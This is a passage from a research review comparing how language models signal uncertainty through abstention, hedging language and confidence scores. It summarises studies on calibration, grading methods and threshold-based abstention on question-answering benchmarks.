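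Moon's study shows how much the grading method can affect measured abstention rates. The main grader was a language model using the SimpleQA instructions. Moon compared it with a program that searched the first sentence of each reply for phrases such as "I don't know" or "not sure". At t = 0.75 without the extra line, both methods classified an average of 12.7% of replies as abstentions. The language model alone classified another 7.7% as abstentions, because those replies gave no usable answer but had no such phrase in the first sentence. Nearly all the abstentions by OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 were of this second kind, so the program found almost none for those models.

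The program also counted some replies as abstentions that the language model counted as attempts. For one version of OLMo 3, about 12% of replies had a listed phrase in the first sentence but were attempts according to the language model. Hedged answers are a likely source of these disagreements, because an answer that opens with "I'm not sure" contains a listed phrase.

On 240 randomly chosen replies with human-reviewed labels, the language model graded 97.1% correctly and the phrase-matching program 83.8%. The choice of grader didn't change the finding that models barely responded to the threshold, but it did affect a finer comparison.

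Moon tested whether the models were declining the right questions by comparing each model's abstentions with the same number of questions chosen for having the lowest P(True). The models' own choices lost about seven more correct answers per hundred abstentions. With the phrase-matching program, only four checkpoints had enough abstentions for the comparison, and for those four the difference rose from about 10 per hundred to 30. The direction of the difference varied between checkpoints, so this doesn't establish that choosing by P(True) is better.

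Unfinished replies can also look like abstentions. An early checkpoint of SmolLM3 hit the length limit on 99% of its replies at t = 0.75, and the grader marked most of them as not attempted. The checkpoint scored +0.16, while the main 12 checkpoints scored between −1.08 and −0.23. A tester who hadn't checked reply lengths might have picked it as the most reliable model.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

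If a model doesn't apply a threshold reliably, the system around it can do so instead. Moon tested a simple version:

1. Instruct the model to answer every question and never abstain.
2. In a new conversation, get the model's P(True) for its answer.
3. Use a set of graded answers to convert P(True) into the accuracy observed at that level.
4. Show the answer if the converted figure is above t, and otherwise abstain.

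Converting P(True) to a probability is necessary because, without this step, the method scored lower at t = 0.75 than always abstaining would. Moon used isotonic regression, which fits a curve that can rise or stay level but never fall, so a higher P(True) never becomes a lower probability. Since these probabilities don't depend on the threshold t, raising t can only reduce coverage or leave it unchanged.

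The table compares this external threshold with the "I abstain" line, with results averaged over the 12 checkpoints. The last column uses the scale from the prompt, where a correct answer scores 1, an abstention t and an error 0. On that scale, the gain over always abstaining is coverage × (accuracy on answered questions − t).

| t | Method | Coverage | Accuracy on answered questions | Gain over always abstaining |
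|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | "I abstain" line | 7% | 82% | +0.025 |
| 0.5 | External threshold | 46% | 71% | +0.092 |
| 0.75 | "I abstain" line | 9% | 84% | +0.008 |
| 0.75 | External threshold | 17% | 82% | +0.012 |
| 0.9 | "I abstain" line | 8% | 81% | −0.005 |
| 0.9 | External threshold | 4% | 89% | +0.001 |

At t = 0.5, the external threshold was clearly better, and this held for all 12 checkpoints. With it, the models answered more than six times as many questions, and accuracy stayed well above the required 50%. The benefit probably came from answering more questions rather than choosing them better, because P(True) had no clear advantage when Moon compared equal numbers of answers. Answering exactly the questions that the model would get right would have gained 0.237, so there was still a lot of room for improvement.

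At 0.75, the difference between the methods was too small to distinguish from zero. At 0.9, the external threshold did slightly better, but neither method differed much from always abstaining.

#### Calibrating on a different set of questions

This test favoured the external threshold because the graded answers came from the same 500 questions. Moon split the data so that no question was used to set its own probability, but the mix of questions was identical. In practice, a system will receive questions that differ from the ones its developers graded.

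When Moon set the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the system with the external threshold answered 29% of the questions at t = 0.75 and scored 0.066 below always abstaining. The formula above implies that only about half of those answers were right, although the system had selected them as more than 75% likely to be correct. The "I abstain" line scored 0.071 higher than the external threshold. When the conversion was set on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the system with the external threshold abstained too often, but it still scored 0.104 higher than the "I abstain" line at t = 0.5.

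Moon's choice of dataset for the conversion changed the cut-off but not the ranking of answers by P(True). PopQA's questions are often obscure, so an answer with the same P(True) is less likely to be correct on that dataset. Moon notes that the datasets also differ in topic, so difficulty may not be the only cause. The remedy, as with recalibrated written scores, is to use a graded sample of the questions the system will receive.

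The sample of graded answers can be too small, but it doesn't have to be huge. In a separate test on OLMo 3 7B at t = 0.75, the external threshold did worse than always abstaining when the sample had 100 answers and slightly better when it had 200. Using all 2,540 answers improved it only a little more. The method also needs an extra query for every answer and access to token probabilities.

### What to report

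Testers should report coverage, the share of questions the model answers, together with accuracy on those answers, and explain how they graded hedged, partial and unfinished replies. They should report results for unanswerable questions separately, because coverage on those should be zero, and averaging them with the rest would make overall coverage depend on how many the test included.

To measure how a model responds to a threshold t, the tester has to run the same questions at two or more values of t and report the coverage at each. It also helps to count the questions that the model declined at a lower threshold but answered at a higher one. Testing a second wording of the rule would show whether the response depends on a particular phrase.

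Over-abstention, or declining questions that the model would have got right, is the easiest problem to miss. Measuring it requires another run in which the model has to answer everything:

correct answers lost = questions declined but answered correctly when forced ÷ all questions answered correctly when forced

Kalai and colleagues' totals allow a rough estimate of how many correct answers models lose by abstaining. GPT-5-mini got 21.8% of the SimpleQA questions right when it had to guess and 16.0% when it could abstain, so it lost about 27% of its correct answers. It also avoided 73% of its errors. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 46% to 37%, losing about 20% of its correct answers.

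The smaller loss doesn't mean that Claude chose its abstentions better. GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions per hundred when forced to, and got about 6 of them right (9%). Judging from its scores, Claude had declined about 33 per hundred and could get about 9 of them right (27%). At a threshold of 0.5, both models were right on average to decline these questions, but at a threshold of 0.2 Claude should have answered more of them. Identifying them would require matching the two runs question by question and checking whether the model gave the same answer in both.

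## Experiments that compare the signals directly

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tests one model's hedges, abstentions and numeric scores on the same items. The model did best with hedges and by far the worst with scores. Most other direct comparisons involve hedges and scores but don't treat abstention as a separate signal, and their results conflict on which of the two is better.

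### Three signals on the same stories

Each item was a very short story with a yes/no question. In one story, a stamp is in a yellow, a white or a black case, and it isn't in the black one. The question is whether it is in the yellow case. The answer is open, because the stamp could be in the white case. A matching story also rules out the white case, which settles the answer. The full set had 300 open stories and 150 settled ones.

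The researchers gave the stories to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with its reasoning mode off. They used a different instruction for each signal and wrote the beginning of the reply for the model to continue.

| Signal | Instruction, in brief | Start of the reply | What counts as uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Answer from the available information | "The stamp" | Wording such as "might be" or "could be" |
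| Abstention | Answer from the available information, or say "I don't know" if it doesn't determine the answer | Only a formatting mark | "I don't know" |
| Score | Rate confidence in the answer to the yes/no question, from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain) | "Confidence:" | Any score below 5 |

On the settled stories, Qwen3-4B consistently expressed certainty by all three signals. On the open stories, it expressed unwarranted certainty in 14% of cases when measured by hedging, 27% by abstention and 80% by confidence scores. If it never expressed uncertainty on a settled story, these rates correspond to AUROCs of 0.93, 0.86 and 0.60 for telling the two kinds of story apart.

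The 14% error rate for hedges depends on how one codes the replies. Another model, Claude Haiku, judged the hedges, and Mazzaccara and colleagues excluded 61 replies to open stories. In 44 of these the model expressed uncertainty and then listed all the candidates, and in 17 it repeated the facts of the story. The remaining 239 replies contained 33 errors. Counting all 61 excluded replies as errors would raise the rate to 31%, slightly worse than abstention. That would be a harsh way to count the 44 lists, which did convey doubt, but it shows that the advantage of hedges over abstention is less certain than their advantage over scores.

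The hedges also did worse in translation. The model expressed uncertainty correctly for 64% of the open stories in Chinese and 44% in Italian.

### How far the story result reaches

These stories test whether a model detects that the evidence doesn't settle a question. They can't test whether its confidence predicts a correct answer, because an open story has no correct yes or no. The prompt also contains everything the model needs, whereas a factual question requires it to judge its own memory. This may be why Qwen3-4B hedged so readily without being told to, when models rarely do so on factual questions.

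In Wang and Zhang's evaluation, the large gap between hedges and scores did not appear on factual questions. On their open-ended questions, a later release of Qwen3-4B had an average AUROC of 0.72 for hedges and 0.73 for simple written scores. The setup also differed in that the model reasoned before answering, but a model of this size can clearly produce informative scores.

The three prompts also differ in how they encourage the model to express uncertainty. The abstention prompt specifies when the model should admit ignorance and supplies the words. The hedge prompt doesn't mention uncertainty, but a reply that begins "The stamp" needs a verb next, so the model only has to choose between "is" and something like "might be". The score prompt mentions uncertainty only as the label at the bottom of the scale. Other wordings might well change the ranking of hedges and abstention.

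It also isn't clear what the scores refer to, because the model wrote each one without first answering yes or no. A 5 might mean that the model was certain the stamp was in the yellow case, or that it was certain the story doesn't settle the matter. The second reading is an inference that Mazzaccara and colleagues didn't test. One way to test it would be to ask for the probability that the stamp is in the yellow case. With two cases left and nothing to favor either, the answer should be 50%, and a reply of 100% would be overconfident.

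### Hedges and scores on factual questions

In a 2025 study of hedging, Tao and colleagues compared four signals on short factual questions and scored each against the correctness of the answers. The signals were the hedges a model used by default when asked for a one-sentence answer, the hedges it used when also told to hedge if uncertain, a written confidence score from 0 to 100, and a sampling-based measure of how much repeated answers differed in meaning.

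The experiments tested three models (GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B) on all of SimpleQA, NQ-Open and PopQA. The table gives averages over the three models, calculated from the reported results.

| Signal | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC | NQ-Open ECE | NQ-Open AUROC | PopQA ECE | PopQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default hedges | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Requested hedges | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
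| Written scores | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.77 |

Asking for hedges improved both calibration and the ranking of answers on NQ-Open, PopQA and SimpleQA. The requested hedges were better calibrated than written scores on all three datasets, but the scores ranked answers better on NQ-Open and PopQA and tied with the hedges on SimpleQA. Sampling performed best overall, though it requires generating several answers per question.

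Tao and colleagues tested seven more models on SimpleQA alone. Over all ten, requested hedges had an average ECE of 0.41, compared with 0.55 for written scores, while the AUROCs were almost equal at 0.68 and 0.67. The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | AUROC, requested hedges | AUROC, written scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.56 | 0.73 |
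| Qwen3-235B | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.82 | 0.49 |

Numeric scores did better than hedging words for four of the five OpenAI models and tied with them for the fifth, GPT-5-mini. Hedging words did better for four of the other five models. Testing only GPT-5 would therefore lead to the opposite recommendation from testing only Claude Sonnet 4.

Most of these models ran with little or no reasoning. In a separate test, letting GPT-5 reason for about 1,000 tokens per question improved its written scores and both kinds of hedge, so the low-effort results may understate how well a reasoning model can express uncertainty with either signal.

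#### How abstentions enter the ranking

Tao and colleagues count abstentions as zero confidence when computing AUROC but leave them out of ECE, so the two scores for a dataset can cover different sets of questions.

The effect on the AUROC of hedges can be large. When Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, it got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong and declined the other 63.2%. Suppose it had written every answer without a hedge, so that all its answers had the same confidence. With the abstentions counted as errors at zero confidence, the AUROC would be

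(63.2 + 20.8 ÷ 2) ÷ 84.0 = 0.88

although the hedges would contain no information at all. This may explain an oddity in the results of Tao and colleagues. GPT-5-mini's default hedges reached an AUROC of 0.76 on SimpleQA but only 0.54 on NQ-Open, where the questions are easier and the model probably abstained less.

The same convention could affect the comparison between hedges and scores. Yona and colleagues found in 2024 that an instruction to hedge when uncertain also tends to produce more abstentions. A form with spaces for an answer and a score may discourage abstentions. If so, the AUROC credits the requested hedges for errors that the model avoided by abstaining. Their ECE may also improve, because the hardest questions drop out of the calculation. Leaving abstentions out of both metrics would isolate the hedges, and using forced answers for the declined questions would be fairer still.

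### Token probabilities, sampling, percentages and hedges in seven languages

Terranova and colleagues made a broader comparison, though on smaller models. They tested 23 versions of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. The four signals were the token probability of the chosen letter, agreement among ten samples, a written percentage and a hedge.

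Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by sampling, hedges and, last, written percentages. Token probabilities were also the best at ranking answers. The written percentages were mostly multiples of five, and some were below 25%, although a model's preferred option out of four should have a probability of at least 25%.

Asking for a hedge also seems to have made the token probabilities less well calibrated. Their average ECE was 0.11 when the model wrote only a letter and 0.28 when it wrote a letter and a hedge after five worked examples. The examples may be part of the cause. In one, the correct answer to an easy question about allergy treatments comes with the phrase "with very little confidence". Examples like this could teach a model that the hedge is unrelated to the answer.

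The ranking changed when the researchers removed the answer options. They gave five instruction-tuned models 500 questions per language and compared hedges with the average token probability of each answer.

| Free-form answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.537 | 0.489 | 0.554 | 27.7% |
| Hedges | 0.490 | 0.405 | 0.564 | 25.1% |

Hedges were now better calibrated, but both signals were far too confident and only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Terranova and colleagues suggest that token probabilities in free text mostly track fluency, because common filler words get a high probability whether or not the fact is right. They didn't test written percentages or sampling in this setting.

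Instruction tuning improved the calibration of both hedges and percentages. It also improved how token probabilities and sampling ranked answers, but made their calibration worse. The percentage result conflicts with that of Zhang and colleagues, who found better-calibrated scores in base models. Terranova and colleagues attribute the improvement to better instruction-following, which matters more when the model has to fill in a form.

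English had the best results on every metric, although its lead over French was significant only for AUROC. Part of the gap arose because models answered fewer questions correctly in the other languages, but language still affected calibration after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Accuracy explained more of the variation for written percentages than for any other signal. One would expect this if the percentages stay high regardless of the question, because the calibration error then rises and falls with the number of wrong answers.

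#### The confidence that people perceive

The confidence ranges that native speakers gave for the hedges didn't match the models' confidence in the hedged answers, so a reader who takes a hedge at face value will often misjudge the model's confidence.

People read hedges differently in different languages, which can also affect the measured calibration. Each language had the same mix of strong and weak expressions, yet the midpoint of the average range was 50% in English, 58% in Italian and 47% in Japanese. A model that is equally accurate in Italian and Japanese could therefore have calibration errors about ten points apart just because people read the phrases differently.

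For 11% of the expressions, the raters' ranges didn't all overlap. In English and Italian the cause was usually one rater who differed from the rest, but in Japanese the raters more often split into groups. One phrase that divided them means roughly "I really don't have confidence, but I'll go with B for now". Some raters put it close to zero and others somewhat higher, a disagreement that an average would hide.

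### Numbers and hedges in different conversations

A signal that works in one kind of conversation may fail in another. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in nine invented situations. In one, the model played an employee answering the boss, and in another a suspect facing an interrogator. The instructions let it express confidence as a percentage, in words or not at all.

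In the neutral situation, most models expressed uncertainty either in words or in numbers, or not at all. When they played a citizen in front of a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, and often used both words and numbers even though the prompt told them to pick one. Calibration varied greatly between situations, even though the questions were the same.

The researchers then asked 100 questions from each of several academic subjects. Here too, the same model could be well calibrated in one subject and badly calibrated in another. Across the experiments, the ECE of the written percentages reached 44%. The hedges ranged from matching correctness perfectly to the reverse, with confident phrases on wrong answers and cautious ones on right answers.

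The paper can't show whether numbers or words were better, because it uses a different measure for each. For words, the researchers used Yule's Y, which depends on how strengthening phrases ("certainly") and weakening phrases ("might") are distributed over right and wrong answers. In its usual form it is

Y = (√(a × d) − √(b × c)) ÷ (√(a × d) + √(b × c))

where a is the number of wrong answers with a weakening phrase, d the number of right answers with a strengthening phrase, b the number of right answers with a weakening phrase and c the number of wrong answers with a strengthening phrase. If a = 15, b = 5, c = 20 and d = 60, then Y = (30 − 10) ÷ (30 + 10) = 0.5.

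Yule's Y becomes extreme when a phrase is rare. For example, a model might use strengthening phrases in 80 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a weakening phrase in only one other answer, also wrong. No correct answer has a weakening phrase, so b is zero and Y is 1, the perfect score, despite the 20 confident errors. Some of the wide variation between subjects may therefore come from small counts. The percentages have a similar problem, since the ECE covers only the answers in which a model gave a percentage.

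The classification of phrases is also debatable. Ulmer and colleagues list "likely", "good chance" and "I believe" as strengthening phrases, although many readers would take "I believe it opened in 1890" as a sign of doubt.

### The studies side by side

Wang and Zhang evaluated hedges alongside written confidence scores in four models, converting each hedge to a fixed number. On their three sets of open-ended questions, the hedges averaged an AUROC of 0.70 and an ECE of 0.25. The simplest written score was slightly better on both (0.72 and 0.23), and scores from the best prompt were clearly better (0.77 and 0.14). Asking five times reduced the differences but didn't change the order.

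Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and reached the opposite conclusion in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. They report that hedges consistently did better than both written scores and token probabilities. Linwei Tao was also first author of the study on short factual questions, but the two studies used different methods.

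| Study | Task | Models | Signals compared | Measure | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazzaccara and colleagues | Stories with open or settled answers | Qwen3-4B | Hedges, abstention, 1–5 scores | Unwarranted certainty | Hedges, then abstention |
| Tao and colleagues | Short factual questions | 10, including GPT-5 | Hedges, written scores, sampling | ECE, AUROC | Sampling overall; requested hedges beat scores on ECE, no clear winner between them on AUROC |
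| Tao, Dong and colleagues | Hard multiple-choice questions | 80 | Hedges, written scores, token probabilities | ECE, AUROC | Hedges |
| Wang and Zhang | Open-ended questions | 4, including GPT-5-mini | Hedges, written scores | ECE, AUROC | Written scores |
| Terranova and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions in 7 languages | 23 small and medium versions | Hedges, written percentages, sampling, token probabilities | ECE, AUROC, Brier score | Token probabilities; hedges beat percentages on ECE |
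| Terranova and colleagues | The same kind of questions without options | 5 | Hedges, token probabilities | ECE, AUROC, Brier score | Hedges on ECE and Brier score, almost equal on AUROC |
| Ulmer and colleagues | Trivia in role play, academic subjects | 6 commercial | Hedges, written percentages | Yule's Y for hedges, ECE for percentages | None, because the measures differ |

### Why the rankings differ

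The type of task matters most for token probabilities. When the answer is a single letter, its probability is the probability of the model's choice, and in the multilingual study this signal outperformed all the others. Tao, Dong and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions, but they averaged the probabilities over the whole response, including some brief reasoning. That average reflects how predictable the wording is as well as how sure the model is of the option, so it was a weaker baseline for judging the hedges.

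Token probabilities can be informative even in free text. Tao and colleagues tested them on two open models, where they gave AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.81 and did better than requested hedges on all three datasets. Those answers were single sentences, which leaves less room for filler. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* also found that token-based confidence, after calibration, separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's choice among ten confidence labels did.

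Prompts account for much of the disagreement about hedges. In the ten-model comparison on SimpleQA, default hedges had an AUROC of only 0.56, so a study that doesn't ask for hedges will probably find them useless. Numeric scores depend on the prompt too. Tao and colleagues used about the simplest request possible, while Wang and Zhang got their best results by asking for several candidate answers with probabilities adding up to 100%. Comparing carefully prompted hedges with scores from a bare request mostly measures the difference in prompting effort.

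Tao, Dong and colleagues avoided some of this by asking for hedges and a score in a single prompt. But the signals can then influence each other, since a model that has just written "probably" may choose a score to match. Bad formatting also inflated the AUROC for hedges. Small models often failed to follow the instructions, and the judge model rated those replies as very uncertain. Many of them were also wrong, so the AUROC rose without showing that the models could tell which of their answers were likely to be wrong.

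The method used to convert hedges to numbers can also change their ECE, even if the model stays the same. Wang and Zhang gave each phrase a fixed value, while Tao, Dong and colleagues had another model judge each answer. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"? (2026)* finds that language models put probability words in much the same order as people do but give them higher values. A judge model that does this would worsen an overconfident model's ECE but hardly change its AUROC.

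Tao and colleagues trained a small model on human ratings of confidence. It came within about 7 points of people's average ratings, compared with 14 points for GPT-5 as a judge. This overstates its accuracy somewhat, because the test included only the 1,622 of 10,000 expressions on which at least three raters roughly agreed. More importantly, human raters don't treat a plain statement as 100% confident. One unhedged sentence in the published examples averaged 78%. A model that states a wrong answer without hedging therefore gets a smaller penalty than one that writes "95%" next to it.

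Unlike VOCAL, Duan and colleagues' method, none of these mappings learns from the answering model's record of right and wrong answers. Liu and colleagues also used such a record, which gave their hedges an advantage over the uncorrected numbers.

The results of Tao and colleagues can support either side, depending on the metric. Suppose a model gets 20% of its answers right. If its wording always reads as 60% confident, the ECE is 0.40. If it always writes a score of 95%, the ECE is 0.75. The wording has a much lower ECE, but neither signal can identify wrong answers because it is the same for every answer. On hard questions, ECE therefore favors whichever signal has the lower average confidence.

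Anyone with graded answers can use them to correct poor calibration but not poor ranking, so AUROC, which measures ranking, is the more useful comparison for them. In direct tests on factual questions, hedges do not consistently have a higher AUROC than numeric scores. Which signal is better depends on the model and the prompt, and both usually do worse than repeated sampling.

### Comparisons still missing

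None of these studies scores all three signals against correctness on current frontier models. Mazzaccara and colleagues included all three but used one small model and questions about evidence. Tao and colleagues used factual questions but counted abstentions as part of the other signals. The strongest models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025, and the results may not hold for their successors.

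Research has concentrated on numbers, which are much easier to extract and score than hedges. Ulmer and colleagues reviewed 53 papers published since 2022 and found that 61% of the methods used numerical expressions, while only 19% dealt with hedges that form a natural part of the answer.

A fair test would first require the model to answer every question, so that each has an answer to grade. The same model would then answer again with hedges, with written scores and with permission to abstain. The tester would need to check that the answers stay the same, or at least report how often they change, and would use the same graded sample to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct given each hedge or score.

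Abstention has no scale, so the easiest way to compare it with the other signals is at equal coverage. If the model abstains on 20 questions out of 100, the tester can pick the 20 answers with the lowest confidence scores and the 20 whose hedging words express the least confidence, breaking ties at random. The signal whose 20 contain the most wrong answers is the best one at that coverage. Repeating this with different instructions about when to abstain would show whether the ranking holds at other levels of caution.

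The experiments in the table used short answers. A long answer, such as a report or a medical explanation, contains many claims, and a single score or refusal can't show which of them are doubtful. Hedges can attach to individual claims, which might be their greatest advantage, but measuring it would need a separate test on long answers.

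## Whether the three signals agree within one model

Suppose a prompt states that a correct answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses ten, and abstaining scores zero. Answering is then better than abstaining only if the probability of being correct is above 10/11, or about 91%. If a model answers and gives a confidence score of 67%, its score contradicts its decision to answer, because at 67% answering loses an average of 2.63 points (0.67 − 0.33 × 10 = −2.63).

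The 67% was GPT-5-mini's average score on Humanity's Last Exam when Wang and colleagues set penalties of ten points or more. The model still answered most of the questions.

### Comparing abstentions with the model's own scores

In that test, RiskEval, the prompt includes the scoring rule, and the model must give either an answer with a numeric confidence score or the word "ABSTAIN". Wang and colleagues tested ten models at penalties from 0 to 100 points. They used 128 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 128 from GSM8K, and all of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The prompt gives the penalty but not the confidence threshold for answering, so the model has to work that out.

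RiskEval's two main measures compare the model's decision with the decision the rule would give for its stated score:

policy consistency = questions where the model's decision matches the rule ÷ all questions

normalised regret = average of |stated confidence − threshold|, counting zero where the decision matches the rule

In the example above, the normalised regret is 0.91 − 0.67 = 0.24. Multiplying the unrounded figure by 1 + L, or 11, gives the same expected loss as before, 2.63 points. Neither measure depends on whether the model's answers are correct, so a model that answers everything with 99% confidence is perfectly consistent at any penalty up to 99 points, however often it is wrong.

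Abstention rates barely changed as the penalty for a wrong answer (L) rose. The stated scores didn't change either, which is correct because the penalty doesn't affect the chance of being right. The table shows six of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of ten or more. Normalised utility is the average number of points per question divided by 1 + L, which equals coverage × (accuracy on answered questions − threshold), so always abstaining scores zero. For the last column, Wang and colleagues ignored the model's own decisions about whether to answer and applied the threshold to its stated scores instead.

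| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Normalised regret | Utility, own decisions | Utility, rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 0.26 | 0.159 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 0.19 | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 76% | 0.12 | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.40 | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 0.62 | 0.117 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
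| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | 94% | 0.49 | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the most consistent model and Qwen3-Next has the lowest regret, but their utilities are among the worst. Both gave such high confidence scores that answering often was consistent with them. GPT-5-nano has the highest regret because its confidence scores were lower, and therefore closer to the truth on an exam it nearly always failed.

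Applying the rule helped all ten models, but mostly by making them abstain more. GPT-5-nano's average confidence is 51%, so few of its scores exceed a threshold of 91%, and its utility of −0.004 is almost the same as the zero a program would get by never answering. Even with the rule, none of the ten models got above zero on this exam at these penalties. The models clearly failed to act on their scores, but the scores also weren't good enough to select a set of answers worth giving.

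On GPQA Diamond, where the confidence scores were better calibrated, the rule raised GPT-5-mini's utility from −0.181 to 0.007 at high penalties. On GSM8K, which was easy for most of the models, the rule changed no model's utility by more than 0.02. GPT-5-nano was consistent on only 2% of GSM8K questions, but its own decisions still did slightly better than the rule. Its answers had to be right more than 91% of the time to score above zero at those penalties. Its average confidence was 81%, but that was too low, and answering was the right decision.

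Wang and colleagues write that models "almost never abstain" at high penalties, which seems too strong for GPT-5-mini. If it had answered every question, its utility of −0.537 would require an accuracy of at least 37%, but its accuracy appears from its calibration figures to be between 9% and 27%. It probably declined between a sixth and two-fifths of the questions, unless unusable replies were also scored as zero. This estimate is still consistent with the finding that the abstention rate is flat.

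The prompt may have contributed to the flatness, because it includes the instruction "provide your best answer", which discourages abstaining. A second version added an instruction to use the stated confidence to decide whether to answer, and to respond "ABSTAIN" when not confident enough. The results barely changed, but this version still included the request for a best answer.

### Evidence that abstention follows confidence

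*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Princeton University, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten as multiple choice with four options. The models first had to answer every question, and the researchers recorded the token probability of the chosen option. In a separate query, each model rated its answer on a scale of ten confidence labels. Later, the models received the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer.

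Confidence from the first round predicted abstention in the second for all four models. For GPT-4o, an extra ten points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Question difficulty, subject matter and the availability of relevant Wikipedia text were much weaker predictors. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the result covers only models that abstained more often.

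A model's abstentions can follow its confidence without reliably catching its errors. GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69%, compared with 64% when it had to answer every question. If its answers were the same in both cases, about 60% of the questions it declined were ones it got right when it had to answer.

#### Written ratings and token probabilities as predictors

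The ten-label ratings predicted correctness poorly. Their AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probabilities. Their ECE was 0.16 to 0.27, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for token probabilities, but this comparison is unfair because the researchers had recalibrated the token probabilities on another 1,000 questions. Before that, the probabilities had an ECE of 0.24 to 0.39 and were worse calibrated than the ratings in three of the four models. Recalibrating the ratings in a similar way lowered their ECE to 0.03 or less, but the difference in AUROC remained.

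Written confidence ratings helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities, and token probabilities helped even after they controlled for the ratings. In Gemma, the ratings predicted abstention better than token probabilities did, but they predicted correctness only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.53). A model's written rating can therefore agree with its decision to abstain even when neither is closely related to whether the answer is right. The ratings and the recalibrated token probabilities correlated at 0.32 to 0.43, well above the 0.135 that Zhang and colleagues found for written scores in 30 open models.

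#### Changing confidence from inside

To test for cause and effect, Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's activations, the numbers a model passes from layer to layer as it processes text. They calculated the difference in average activations between 25 questions on which Gemma strongly favored answering over abstaining and 25 on which it favored answering only slightly. They added this difference to Gemma's activations, or subtracted it, on 500 other questions.

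Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions without intervention. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on answered questions fell from 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme to 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme, so the extra answers were somewhat less accurate.

This is good evidence that something resembling confidence affects abstention, but it doesn't completely isolate confidence. Gemma also gave the abstain option different probabilities in the two groups of questions, so the added difference probably contains part of the decision to abstain. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but their measure of that shift includes the change in the abstain option's probability, which is very close to the outcome they were trying to explain.

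#### When the prompt states a confidence level

In the last part of the experiment, the models were prompted to answer only if they were more than T% confident and otherwise to choose the fifth option, which now meant consulting an all-knowing model. T ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. All four models abstained more as T rose.

| Model | Abstention rate with no stated T | Confidence at which it abstained half the time, no stated T | T at which it would abstain half the time when 80% confident |
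|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 77% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 38% | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 44% | 68% | 67% |

A model that followed the instruction exactly would have 80% in the last column. All four were too cautious here and switched too early, perhaps because models abstain more readily when it means asking an all-knowing model for help than when it means giving up. They also switched gradually. According to the fitted curve, DeepSeek's chance of abstaining on an answer it was 80% confident in rose from about 16% at T = 10 to 59% at T = 90, instead of jumping from 0 to 100%.

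Gemma's result depended on the wording of the prompt. With the prompt used for the other models, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until T reached 80, and the threshold had no significant effect. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced 100% abstention at T = 100. Gemma can respond to a stated threshold, but the original prompt didn't show this.

### Rewarding "I don't know" in the prompt

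A prompt can also make abstaining more attractive by offering a reward for it. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on PopQA with prompts that announced a reward for "I don't know" and asked for a confidence score in the same reply. After each abstention, the model also had to give its best guess and a confidence score for that guess, and the researchers graded the guess.

The table gives the results for GPT-5-mini when a correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one. The threshold, (r + L)/(1 + L), rises with the reward r.

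| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy on answered questions | Share of errors avoided by abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 85% | 51% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 69% | 58% | 49% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 69% | 58% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 68% | 58% | 49% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 65% | 60% | 54% |

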